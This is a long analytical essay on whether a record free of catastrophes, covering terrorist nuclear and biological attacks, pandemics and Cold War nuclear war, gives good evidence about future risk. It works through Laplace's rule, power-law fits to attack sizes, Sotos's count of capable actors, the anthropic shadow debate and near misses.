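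Conditions may also change, which would make the past a weaker guide to the future. If a bomb once needed an industrial plant and now needs only a workshop, the earlier years are evidence about whether terrorists could build the plant. Laplace himself wrote that if people change the coin at each throw, "the past can shed no light upon the future". A weapon becoming easier to build is a less extreme change, because some things, such as how many people want to kill, may stay the same.

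The third assumption is that capable actors existed in every year counted. Years without them shouldn't count. The nuclear record might begin in about 1990, when Aum Shinrikyo set up its first weapons laboratory and terrorists with serious ambitions for such weapons were starting to appear. That would leave 36 years, raising the rule of three's figure from 3.7 to 8.3 per cent and Laplace's from 1.2 to 2.6 per cent. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* suggests trying several plausible starting dates and averaging the results.

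Errors of this kind can also exaggerate the danger. If governments have steadily improved how they guard nuclear material, earlier years were riskier than the coming ones, and a calculation that assumes a constant rate will overstate the future risk.

### Russell's chicken

People often use a story about a bird to argue that a safe past proves nothing. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell (1912) describes a chicken that expects food from the man who has fed it every day of its life, but one day he wrings its neck instead. Nassim Nicholas Taleb's better-known version uses a turkey before Thanksgiving. After 100 days of food, Laplace's rule would put the chance of disaster the next day at 1 in 102.

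Russell concluded that the chicken needed "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature". A chicken that had watched the farmer kill the previous flock would also have been reasoning from experience, but it would have known what to expect. The chicken's mistake was to rely on its own short record when other evidence could have shown why farmers keep chickens.

Knowing the mechanism can also make people more confident than the record alone would. Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years long and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He immediately added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what causes day and night. The philosopher John Norton uses the calculation to illustrate how a result can come from the wrong inductive method rather than from the evidence.

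In the nuclear case, the scarcity of fissile material supports an estimate below Laplace's 1.2 per cent for as long as the scarcity lasts. In Bostrom's story, anyone who understood what Szilard had found should have given no weight to the absence of nuclear explosions in human history. But the comparison with the turkey gives a reason to expect disaster only if the critic can identify something that would end the safe record, as the farmer ends the turkey's.

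### Learning from smaller attacks

A record with no catastrophes usually contains many smaller disasters, and their sizes are evidence about larger ones. Deaths in terrorist attacks have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most attacks kill a few people and a small number kill hundreds of times as many. Adults' heights, by contrast, cluster around an average. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) found in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* that small and large attacks fit a single pattern, and they saw no reason to think that the large ones need a different explanation.

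In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2013), Clauset and Woodard used this pattern to estimate how surprising September 11 was. They removed the attack on New York, listed with 2,749 deaths, from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 so that it could not influence the answer. The largest remaining attack was a 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people. They then fitted curves to the upper end of the data, which in most of their calculations meant attacks that killed at least ten people.

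One of the curves was a power law, in which the share of attacks that kill at least x people is proportional to x^−1.4, so attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. On this curve, about 1 in 2,600 of the attacks that kill at least ten people kill 2,749 or more, which is the scale of September 11. The database had 994 attacks that killed at least ten people, so the chance of at least one on that scale was about 32 per cent.

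That simple calculation treats the fitted curve as exact. To allow for chance in the data, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from the list of attacks, refitted the curve to each one and averaged the results. They also tried two other curves, which fit about as well but eventually fall faster.

| Curve | Chance of an attack as deadly as September 11, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
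| Power law, from ten deaths upwards | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point chosen afresh for each sample | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Even the lowest of these estimates means that September 11 was not a freak event. The estimate based on attacks recorded before 1998, nearly all of them international, is higher still, at 48 per cent. An analyst in the late 1990s could therefore have seen the danger in the data before any attack on that scale had been recorded.

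The forecast for 2012 to 2021 depended heavily on how common terrorism would be. With about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, roughly the level of 2007, the three types of curve gave a 19 to 46 per cent chance of another attack as deadly as September 11. With 400 a year the range was 4 to 12 per cent, and with 10,000 it was 64 to 94 per cent. September 11 was still the deadliest attack on record when the decade ended. That fits the two lower forecasts, though one decade is a weak test of either.

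The method assumes that the distribution of attack sizes stays the same over time, and the data give some support for this. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8 per cent.

### From thousands of deaths to millions

Clauset and Woodard did not estimate the chance of an attack that kills a million people. That toll is about 2,000 times that of the largest attack used to fit their curves. Extending their power law that far gives a chance of about 0.01 per cent over the 40 years, but the curve they fitted to international attacks alone gives roughly 25 times as much. The log-normal and stretched exponential curves eventually fall faster than any power law. The curves' estimates differ by a factor of about three at 2,749 deaths, where there are some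 data nearby, and the gap widens beyond that.

Statisticians who discussed the study had doubts about it even at the scale of September 11. Paddock (2013) reports in the journal's editorial that they questioned whether attacks are independent events that all come from one distribution. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in a reply to the study, were wary of assuming that this distribution stays the same across time and place. They also tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In four of six set-ups, the method's 90 per cent ranges contained that probability about as often as they should, but in the other two they did so only 64 and 71 per cent of the time.

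A bigger problem for the longer extrapolation is that weapons differ in how they cause harm. Nearly all the attacks in the database used explosives, guns, fire or knives, whose damage stops when the attack does, whereas a contagious disease keeps spreading. Chemical and biological attacks were so rare in the data that Clauset and Woodard's estimated probability of a September 11-sized one ranged from zero to 8.5 per cent. A curve fitted mostly to bombings could greatly underestimate the risk from a new kind of weapon, or overestimate it if no terrorist ever overcomes the practical difficulties. Clauset and Woodard thought the process behind the attacks was unlikely to stay constant in the long term, partly because technology changes.

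The sizes of past attacks are therefore good evidence about attacks several times larger than any yet seen if the weapons are similar, but poor evidence about engineered pandemics.

### Why start from a base rate

A forecaster who rejects every base rate usually estimates the probability of an event by imagining how it might happen. Scenarios become more convincing as they become more detailed, but each detail makes them less likely. If a plot needs six things to go right and each has an even chance, the plot has a 1.6 per cent chance of success. Somebody who has just read a gripping account of it will probably guess higher. The same disaster may also happen in other ways, so the figure for a single plot can be too low. Without a record to check against, it is hard to tell which error is larger.

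People with different intuitions can start from the same base rate, and then have to explain why they depart from it. Williams shows how this worked in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where teams estimated the risk of a natural disease that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. Most teams began with a historical rate of about 0.3 per cent a year and then listed reasons to adjust it. Air travel and ageing populations could make such a pandemic more likely, while vaccines, antibiotics and better monitoring could make it less likely. Most ended up below the historical rate, and a reader who thinks they overestimated the effect of vaccines can see where to disagree.

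Forecasters have no such history to start from when they estimate the risk of human extinction. In the survey after the tournament, the specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction from disease by 2100 was about 80 times that of the superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions. Only seven specialists answered, and the two groups may have differed for reasons other than the lack of history. The groups gave fairly similar answers to narrower questions about laboratory leaks and biological attacks.

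The tournament also showed the main danger of base rates, because most forecasters used a rate of zero for most biological weapons questions. Zero is a fair description of the past, but forecasting zero means treating something as impossible because it has not happened yet. Even Laplace's rule is better. For a terrorist nuclear explosion, a forecaster could start from the rule's 1.2 per cent, lower it because states control fissile material, and raise it again if there were evidence that the material had become easier to get.

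## What changes when more people have the means

A yearly base rate gives the same weight to a year in which two people could have caused a catastrophe as to a year in which two thousand could. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, introduced a model that includes the number of people as well as the number of years. The paper examines how long a society can expect to last once biotechnology gives thousands or millions of individuals a power that only a few have had before.

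### Sotos's model

The model has two inputs. E is the number of capable actors, and P is the chance that any one of them triggers a civilization-ending technology in a given year. Civilization survives for y years only if every actor holds back in every year:

chance of survival = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time is the number of years it takes for this chance to fall to one half. For small P, it is about 0.7/(E × P), where 0.7 is the rounded natural logarithm of 2. Doubling the number of actors therefore halves the median.

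In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) sets P at one in a million and tries several values of E. He counts about 180,000 people who each wrote at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He also counts the very rich, in case an attack takes more money than knowledge. The table applies his formula to each group.

| Who counts as a capable actor | Number | Median survival |
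|---|---|---|
| People and families with $50 billion | 24 | 29,000 years |
| People and families with $10 billion | 228 | 3,000 years |
| People and families with $1 billion | 2,755 | 251 years |
| Authors of five or more papers on genetic techniques | 180,000 | 3.8 years |

The paper's title refers to a corollary: in a world that already has 3,000 capable actors, one more with the same P, human or machine, shortens the median time by only 28 days.

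The mathematician Cooper had already proposed a bleaker model. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) argues that any species able to build rockets will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetics, and will then die out when some individual designs a germ that kills everyone. Cooper uses this to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in such a large universe. Sotos's model allows for slower endings. For half of all civilizations to fail within ten years, E × P has to be about 0.07, which means 70,000 capable actors if P is one in a million. With 700 actors and the same P, it would take about a thousand years. Both men offer their models as explanations for the Fermi paradox, but intelligent life may simply be rare, so the lack of any sign of other civilizations is weak evidence for either model.

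### Counting actor-years

*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* records a typical argument from past safety by Swiss life scientists. Most of them thought the risk of misuse was very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They pointed out that the tools had been available for years and that the only large-scale misuse had been the anthrax letters of 2001.

The risk in Sotos's model depends on the number of actor-years. He counts two people who could start a global nuclear catastrophe, presumably the American and Russian presidents. Eighty years with two actors make 160 actor-years, so by the rule of three, P is at most 3/160, or about 1.9 per cent per actor-year. If P were at this upper bound and 1,000 people had the same power, a catastrophe within a year would be almost certain, and the median wait would be about two weeks.

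Few people would think P is close to that high, but we can't rule it out from eighty safe years with two actors. To show that 1,000 actors pose a total risk of less than 1 per cent a year, we would need about 300,000 actor-years without a catastrophe, which would take two actors 150,000 years.

The new actors may also differ from the old ones. A president has advisers, procedures and an enemy who can retaliate, while a biologist working alone has none of these. Even a good estimate of P for presidents would therefore be little help in estimating P for biologists.

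The Swiss scientists have a better case than the nuclear comparison suggests, because many biologists have had relevant skills for some time. Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could engineer a virus. If all of them had been able to do so for ten years, the record would contain 890,000 actor-years without a deliberate epidemic, and P would be at most about 3.4 in a million. A safe record becomes weaker evidence of future safety when the number of capable actors grows, but not merely because the number is large. After ten safe years with a constant number, the total risk is probably below 30 per cent a year, whether there were ten actors or a million. If the number then grows tenfold, the bound rises to three catastrophes a year, which is too high to be reassuring.

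Steady growth causes the same problem. If the number of capable actors doubles every ten years, the next ten years will contain as many actor-years as the entire past. Based on the record alone, the chance of a safe decade under Laplace's rule would therefore be only about one in two, however far back the record went. Other evidence that P is low could raise that estimate.

### Testing the assumptions

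The most doubtful number in Sotos's calculation is P. He thinks one in a million is probably too low for molecular biologists who know how to end civilization. Righetti's estimates imply a lower number. He thinks about one in five attacks would grow into an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. He also estimates 0.3 attempts a year per million biologists with doctorates, so each biologist's yearly chance of causing such an epidemic would be about 0.06 in a million. At that rate, 180,000 people would have even odds of causing one within about 64 years, and most such epidemics would fall far short of ending civilization.

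Civilization's survival since Sotos's count is also some evidence against his most alarming figure. If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending civilization from 2016 onwards, the chance of it surviving to the end of 2026 would have been about 14 per cent. Probably far fewer people are capable of ending it, or that yearly chance is lower, or both.

Publishing papers is a poor measure of capability. Many authors contribute one technique to a large team and could not do the rest alone, while some capable people publish little. Counting rich people is also a poor measure, since nobody knows what such an attack would cost. Sotos supports the $1 billion figure with the opinion of one geneticist he knew, and he admits that this part of his paper is speculative.

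The model also assumes that actors decide independently and that P stays constant. Righetti notes that terrorism tends to come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and publicity may inspire imitators. If attacks cluster this way, the risk is below average in quiet years and above it in bad ones, so a record from a quiet period can understate the risk. The evidence on imitation is mixed. Covid-19 showed how much harm a pandemic can do, but it doesn't seem to have made Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

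Finally, Sotos assumes that one use of the technology would end civilization, and he includes no separate term for defence. Better vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring would lower P, and if they halved P every time E doubled, the total risk would stay the same. Sotos expects defence to fall behind because a germ can spread before anyone has a vaccine, and defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack. Attackers do have these advantages, but that doesn't show that a single attack would end civilization, since even a terrible pandemic might leave enough people and institutions to recover.

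### Different people, unknown risks

In reality, some actors are far more dangerous than others. For the same average P, these differences slightly lower the chance of survival. Two actors who each have a 10 per cent chance of causing disaster leave an 81 per cent chance of survival (0.9 × 0.9). If one has a 20 per cent chance and the other has none, the average is the same but the chance of survival is 80 per cent.

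When the probabilities are small, this effect almost disappears and only their total matters. Sotos shows that an actor with three times the usual P counts as three actors. One very dangerous person can therefore add more risk than thousands of others combined. If one of the 2,755 billionaires and billionaire families had a 15 per cent yearly chance of ending civilization, the median would drop from 251 years to 4.2. Almost all of this drop comes from the higher total, since spreading the same total evenly over the group would give a median of 4.5 years.

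Uncertainty about a P that everyone shares has the opposite effect, which can be large. Suppose the total yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 10 per cent, so that it averages 5 per cent. If the risk were known to be 5 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 50 years would be about 8 per cent. With the uncertainty, the chance is about 50 per cent, because civilization is certain to survive if the risk is zero and almost certain to fail if it is 10 per cent.

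Each safe year also tells us something about the risk in this case. After ten safe years, the chance that the risk is 10 per cent falls from 50 to 26 per cent, and after fifty it is about 0.5 per cent. If the risk were known to be 5 per cent, fifty safe years would have been good luck, and the risk in the next year would still be 5 per cent.

Since nobody knows P, a defender of the argument from past safety can fairly use this reasoning. But past safety is mainly evidence about the total risk during those years. Suppose P is equally likely to be zero or one in a million, and there have been only 100 capable actors. Even if P were one in a million, the total risk would have been just 0.01 per cent a year, so fifty safe years would lower the probability of that value only from 50 to 49.9 per cent. If the number of actors then rose to 100,000, the same value would mean a risk of almost 10 per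 cent a year, and we would still have almost no idea whether it was correct.

### Long and short chains

Sotos's model treats capability as all or nothing. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, instead model actors with different levels of "power", many of them weak and a few very strong. In their model, a biological attack is a chain of steps that must all succeed, and the chance of success at each step rises along an S-shaped curve as power increases. A successful attack is likely to come from a strong actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. But if the chain gets shorter, weak actors can quickly become the likelier source.

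As a simplified example, suppose a professional programme has a 90 per cent chance of success at each step and an amateur has a 10 per cent chance. With ten steps, the programme succeeds about a third of the time and an amateur once in ten billion tries. If a million amateurs tried, they would almost certainly all fail. With six steps, we should expect one of the million to succeed, and with three steps, a thousand. Removing a step makes an amateur ten times as likely to succeed but hardly changes the programme's chances. The million amateurs would almost certainly all fail with eight steps too, so their past failures are a poor guide to how close amateurs are to succeeding.

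Sandberg and Nelson find that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one does most to limit who can succeed. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, thinks that finding out whether a new germ would spread in the real world is vastly harder than the other steps. Its spread depends mostly on the people or animals it infects and how they live, so nobody can calculate it from the germ's design. Montague argues that testing it would require a large programme that intelligence agencies could detect, and concludes that poorly funded actors cannot create a new germ capable of global catastrophe.

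If Montague is right, E, the number of capable organizations, is tiny. With E at 30 and P at one in a million, Sotos's formula gives a median of about 23,000 years. But Montague is making a judgement in estimating that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than earlier ones. The argument also applies mainly to new germs, whereas the influenza strain that returned in 1977 had already spread around the world once. Montague answers that doctors and governments would know much better how to respond to a familiar disease. That lowers the likely death toll but doesn't rule out a disaster.

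### How many people would do it

P depends partly on the size of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Torres (2016) argues in *Who would destroy the world?* that most terrorists don't belong to this group, because their goals require humanity to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have won Northern Ireland by destroying the world.

Torres finds more likely candidates among apocalyptic believers who want to destroy the world in order to save it, environmental extremists who want humanity gone, and people, such as school shooters, who want to kill as many others as possible before they die. Followers of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality's ultimate aim is to minimize suffering, are also candidates. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to call for ending the human race. Some of these people might become a threat only once powerful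 weapons were widely available.

Torres describes motives but doesn't count the people who have them. Righetti tries to estimate how often people would act on such motives, using comparisons with other kinds of behaviour. In the table, an attempt means at least a month's work on making a virus for an attack. The last two columns apply each rate to the 89,000 people he thinks could engineer a virus, and to a hypothetical world in which all eight billion people could.

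| Basis for the estimate | Attempts per million people per year | If 89,000 people could do it | If everyone could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme beliefs, and how often people act on them (lowest figure) | 0.00002 | One in 560,000 years | One in 6 years |
| Past attempts to get unconventional weapons | 0.01 | One in 1,100 years | 80 a year |
| Attempts to assassinate American presidents | 0.1 | One in 110 years | 800 a year |

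The highest rate is 5,000 times the lowest, but all three fit the clean record, because even the highest would produce an attempt only about once a century among 89,000 people. If everyone had the means, even the lowest rate would produce an attempt about every six years. Evidence about the size of the residual therefore matters much more for judging today's risk than for judging a world with easy nukes.

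All three rates are rough. Righetti treats the belief-based figure as a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies. Public records may also miss most attempts. He found about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, roughly one every three years, but some specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

A catastrophe could happen without anyone wanting one. Torres imagines 500 people, each with a "doomsday button" and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance of disaster within a decade would be 99 per cent. The accident rate is invented, but the example shows that finding every member of the apocalyptic residual would not be enough if many careless people had the same power.

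### Can the wish and the skill coincide?

A sceptic can accept that some people want mass death and that others could cause it, and still doubt that anyone belongs to both groups. Suppose one person in a million has the wish, which makes 8,000 people worldwide, and 89,000 have the skill. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be about 0.09, so probably nobody would have both. If people with the wish were also ten times less likely than others to have the skill, the expected number would fall to about 0.009. This would explain the safe record even if policing had prevented nothing.

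This protection weakens as the skill spreads. If 89 million people had the skill, we should expect about 89 of them to have the wish as well, or about nine if people with the wish were still ten times less likely to have the skill. Righetti's interviews also suggest that the skill and the wish may sometimes go together. Biologists are more likely to think of an epidemic as a weapon, and people are more willing to spend a year on a project if they expect it to work.

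*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* goes further and argues that past attacks were rare mostly because technology was limited. On this view, many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available, and most of the risk comes from actors with relatively few resources. It is hard to verify that there are many such people, and Righetti's lowest rate would make them extremely rare. The sceptic's argument is still strong while an attack takes years of training. It would be much weaker if a tool, such as a future AI system, could supply the skill to someone who had only the motive.

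## Whether our own survival distorts the record

A critic of the argument from past safety can object that our survival proves nothing, because if some past disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. The online essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, which rejects this objection, describes how people apply it to the Cold War. They argue that nuclear war might have wiped out humanity in the 1960s in 99 per cent of possible worlds, and we would still have been born in one of the others.

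If the objection is right, a clean record is worthless as evidence about the risk of the worst catastrophes. The objection would also undermine Toby Ord's argument that natural extinction risks must be low because humanity has lasted so long.

### The anthropic shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom raised the objection in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), partly in response to the safety case for the RHIC collider. Observers always find themselves on a planet that has survived so far, so the nearly four billion years that life on Earth has lasted does not by itself show that planet-destroying disasters are extremely rare. Even if disasters typically sterilized each region of space every 10,000 years, the few observers who existed would have no such disaster in their past.

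Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that did not depend on our own survival. For example, no other planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole, and astronomers would have noticed if one had. This kind of evidence doesn't work for the feared change in the state of empty space, because nobody could see it coming. For that case they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late for a habitable planet. If such disasters were common, nearly all civilizations would have arisen much earlier than ours. They concluded that such a disaster strikes a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

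*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave the effect its name. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers. The paper's example is a giant volcanic eruption with a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given million years and a 90 per cent chance of wiping out humanity if it does. Ćirković had already used this example in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

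If 1,000 planets faced this risk, about 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets with no eruption gives 550 with anyone to study the past. Only 50 of these, or 9 per cent, would have an eruption in their record, while the true risk was 50 per cent, about 5.5 times as high.

The gap grows as the disaster becomes more lethal. If an eruption always killed everyone, survivors on any planet would find no such eruption in their past, however likely one was. For such events, Ćirković and colleagues write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They see a possible sign of the shadow in the Earth's impact craters, because hardly any of the very large ones are recent. But if large impacts are rare, we would also expect few in any short recent period.

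### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic about surviving planets but argues that the conclusion doesn't follow. His reply has three steps:

- **A.** Long survival is evidence that the rate of potentially fatal events is low.
- **B.** Given that life has survived, the true rate is probably higher than the rate in the record.
- **C.** These two effects cancel, so the rate in the record is a good guide after all.

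He thinks that people who believe in the shadow have concentrated on B and neglected A.

Suppose life has lasted 100 generations, geologists have found one giant eruption in that time, and each such eruption has a 90 per cent chance of ending all life. Is the chance of an eruption per generation more likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent?

Step A uses survival alone as evidence. The chance of a fatal eruption is 0.9 per cent per generation at the lower rate and 9 per cent at the higher one. Life therefore has a 40 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations at the lower rate (0.991¹⁰⁰) and about a 0.008 per cent chance at the higher one (0.91¹⁰⁰), so survival favours the lower rate by about 5,050 to 1.

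Step B covers only planets where life survived. At the higher rate, we would normally expect ten eruptions in 100 generations, but life usually survives only where very few happen to occur, so survivors' records contain 1.1 on average. At the lower rate, they contain 0.1 on average. A survivor's record of one eruption is therefore close to the average at the higher rate but well above it at the lower rate, which favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1.

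Step C combines the two.

| Evidence | Chance if the rate is 1% | Chance if the rate is 10% | Rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life lasts 100 generations | 40% | 0.008% | 1%, by 5,050 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that life lasts | 9% | 37% | 10%, by 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.7% | 0.003% | 1%, by 1,250 to 1 |

Ordinary coin-flipping gives the same answer. If someone flips a biased coin 100 times and gets heads once, the result favours a 1 per cent chance of heads over a 10 per cent chance by 1,250 to 1. The only difference in the eruption case is an extra factor for surviving the one eruption:

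chance of one eruption that life survives = 100 × p × (1 − p)⁹⁹ × 0.1

Here p is the chance of an eruption in each generation. The final 0.1 doesn't depend on p, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The reply also applies to disasters that nobody could survive. A hundred generations without one are about 14,000 times as likely if the risk per generation is 1 per cent as they are if it is 10 per cent. Thomas compares this to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row, which should make anyone confident that the coin is very unlikely to land heads. As with any clean record, though, 100 safe generations cannot rule out a risk of 2 or 3 per cent per generation.

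Thomas applies the same reasoning to a 2019 study of human extinction by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years, which is around a million times more likely if the yearly risk of natural extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. The three researchers worried that this evidence might be misleading if a species needs a very long time to become able to study its own past. Thomas answers that surviving for that long is itself evidence of a low risk. He also finds that Tegmark and Bostrom discarded useful evidence. At 95 per cent confidence, their method gives an average time between disasters of at least 2.5 billion years, while counting the years of survival raises that minimum to 4.5 billion.

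### A fishing net, a dog and a Martian

The idea of the shadow owes much of its appeal to a fishing analogy. Sarah uses a net with six-inch holes, and all the fish she catches are longer than six inches. Her catch is no evidence about smaller fish, because they would have slipped through. Total catastrophes seem to be missing from our record for the same reason.

But suppose Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The large holes are then evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. The weight of her evidence depends on how likely it is under each hypothesis. It does not matter in itself that she could not have had different evidence. Likewise, our existence is evidence that disasters are rare, because we are more likely to exist if they are.

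Survivors can still mislead if a researcher selects them because they survived. Ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet tell us little about the diet if the researcher chose them for having reached 100. The result would be impressive if the researcher had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100. Sceptics who list only the inventions that turned out to be safe make the same selection error as the researcher who starts with centenarians.

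Thomas's example of a barking dog shows why the survival factor drops out of the calculation. Jacob flips a coin to find out how biased it is. Each time it lands heads, his dog has a 90 per cent chance of barking. After 100 flips, there has been one head and no barking. If Jacob had not been watching the coin, the silence would have suggested that there were few heads. But he has counted the heads, so the silence gives him no further evidence about the coin's bias.

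A bark does not kill Jacob, whereas a fatal eruption would have prevented anyone from studying the record. Thomas therefore adds Jill, who studies the Earth's history from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She could have found Earth dead, so the shadow does not affect her, and she can estimate the eruption rate in the ordinary way. Jack, on Earth, has the same geological evidence. Each also knows which of the two they are, but this has no bearing on volcanoes, so they should reach the same estimate. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, makes the broader criticism that the same kind of selection problem can arise for any set of things, not just observers.

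### Assumptions that could restore the shadow

Thomas assumes that if you know a coin's chance of landing heads, you should normally expect heads with that probability, however many people the result might bring into existence. Some philosophers instead start by imagining that you know you exist but not who you are or when you live. In one version, the self-sampling assumption (the "SSA" in the essay's title), you then reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. Your conclusion can depend on which group you choose.

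The shadow returns if there are very many inhabited planets and the group contains only observers at our stage of history. With enough planets, life on some would last 100 generations even at the higher eruption rate. Everyone in the group would, by definition, live on one of those planets. Our survival would then no longer favour the lower rate, so step A would disappear and only step B would remain.

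Such a narrow group is hard to justify, and it is hard even to say which aliens would count as being at our stage. If the group includes everyone who ever lives, we might have lived in an early generation on a doomed planet, so reaching the hundredth is again evidence of safety. This wider group also leads to the "doomsday argument", in which our early place in history is evidence that humanity will not last long. That argument is also controversial, but it is a separate reason for pessimism. Under another approach, the self-indication assumption, worlds with more observers are more likely, and there is no shadow either.

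The following example also counts against the idea that survival teaches us nothing. Suppose a traveller has to cross a canyon and come back, using either of two rope bridges. One drops 99 per cent of the people who use it and the other drops 1 per cent. She doesn't know which is which, so she picks one at random, and she gets across. Travellers who return by the same bridge survive the round trip about 49 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for those who switch. If her survival taught her nothing, she would have no reason to prefer either bridge for the return.

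### Disasters that leave witnesses

The dispute hardly matters for terrorism. The destruction of a city would leave billions of people alive to record it, and an epidemic that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9 per cent of humanity alive. Even at Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization, 85 per cent of people could survive. Our survival therefore barely explains why the record contains no such attacks. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that their limits generally do not apply to disasters made possible by new technology, such as extinction through engineered microorganisms. Ćirković and colleagues deal mainly with natural hazards.

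Nuclear war is an intermediate case. Suppose it would have killed 80 per cent of humanity. If the chance of war had been 50 per cent, then across many worlds about one living person in six would be in the aftermath of a war. If the chance had been 90 per cent, nearly two in three would be. So even someone who fully accepts the anthropic shadow argument should treat a peaceful past as some evidence that the risk was closer to 50 per cent than to 90.

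### Near misses

A record without catastrophes can still contain near misses, and some of the best known are from the Cold War. The Strategist's *On the eve of destruction?* (2018) describes how, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one man aboard a Soviet submarine overrode another who wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. On another occasion, a warning system mistook the moon for a Soviet missile with more than 99 per cent confidence. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* mentions the 1961 accident in which a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear warheads broke apart over North Carolina.

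People who knew these events well disagreed about the danger. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at 1 per cent. Bostrom notes that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, two prominent scholars of international security, think the probability of nuclear war has always been very low. The peaceful end of the Cuban crisis does little to settle the disagreement, because it was 99 per cent likely on Bundy's estimate and about 58 per cent likely on the midpoint of Kennedy's. It therefore favours Bundy's estimate by only 1.7 to 1.

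A larger number of near misses is more informative. Alan Phillips, a campaigner against nuclear weapons, listed 20 mishaps that might have started a war and thought there were probably 40 in all. He speculated that each might have had a 1 per cent chance of causing one, or even 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, the chance of getting through all 40 would have been 67 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-three chance of war. At 10 per cent, it would have been only 1.5 per cent, so our survival is strong evidence that most of these mishaps were less dangerous than that.

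Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, made a more detailed estimate. For the Cuban crisis, he averaged Bundy's figure with the midpoint of Kennedy's range, which gave about 21 per cent. He then lowered this figure because he assumed that war would have required a major provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and none occurred. He counted the other Cold War crises together as equal to a second Cuban crisis. For mishaps, he estimated how often people would mistake a false alarm for an attack and how often that mistake would lead to war.

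| What the estimate includes | Chance of nuclear war during the Cold War |
|---|---|
| Crises that actually occurred | 14.3% |
| Mishaps that actually occurred | 34.9% |
| Both | 44.3% |
| Crises, mishaps and conventional wars, including those that might have occurred | 60.9% |

On the last figure, the superpowers had a 39 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war, which is why Bostrom cites Lundgren as putting it below 50 per cent. Their chance was slightly better than even if we count only the crises and mishaps that actually happened.

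Most of the inputs are Lundgren's own judgements. When he halved or doubled each of the seven main factors behind the 44.3 per cent figure, choosing whichever lowered the risk, the result fell to 7.3 per cent. Changing them all in the other direction raised it to 91.2 per cent. He argues that such ranges don't entitle people to believe whatever they like, which is fair, but this one is too wide to rule out either Kennedy's view or a fairly optimistic one.

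### Fragility or working safeguards

One event greatly affects Lundgren's estimate. On 26 September 1983, sunlight caused Soviet early-warning satellites to report five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence and standard procedure required him to treat the warning as real. He later explained that the system was new and that an attack with only five missiles made no sense.

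Lundgren treats the Petrov incident as a failure of the Soviet system, in which only an officer who broke the rules prevented the warning from going further. He counts it as the only time in 66 years that anyone mistook a mishap for an attack. But Petrov can also be seen as a safeguard doing his job. Without the incident, Lundgren's estimate of the risk from mishaps falls from 34.9 to 14.6 per cent.

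By contrast, leaving out the Soviet alarm over Able Archer, a NATO exercise held later that year, lowers the estimate only to 33.2 per cent. In Lundgren's model, a scare that ends without a mistake counts both as another opportunity for war and as evidence that people usually recognize false alarms, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

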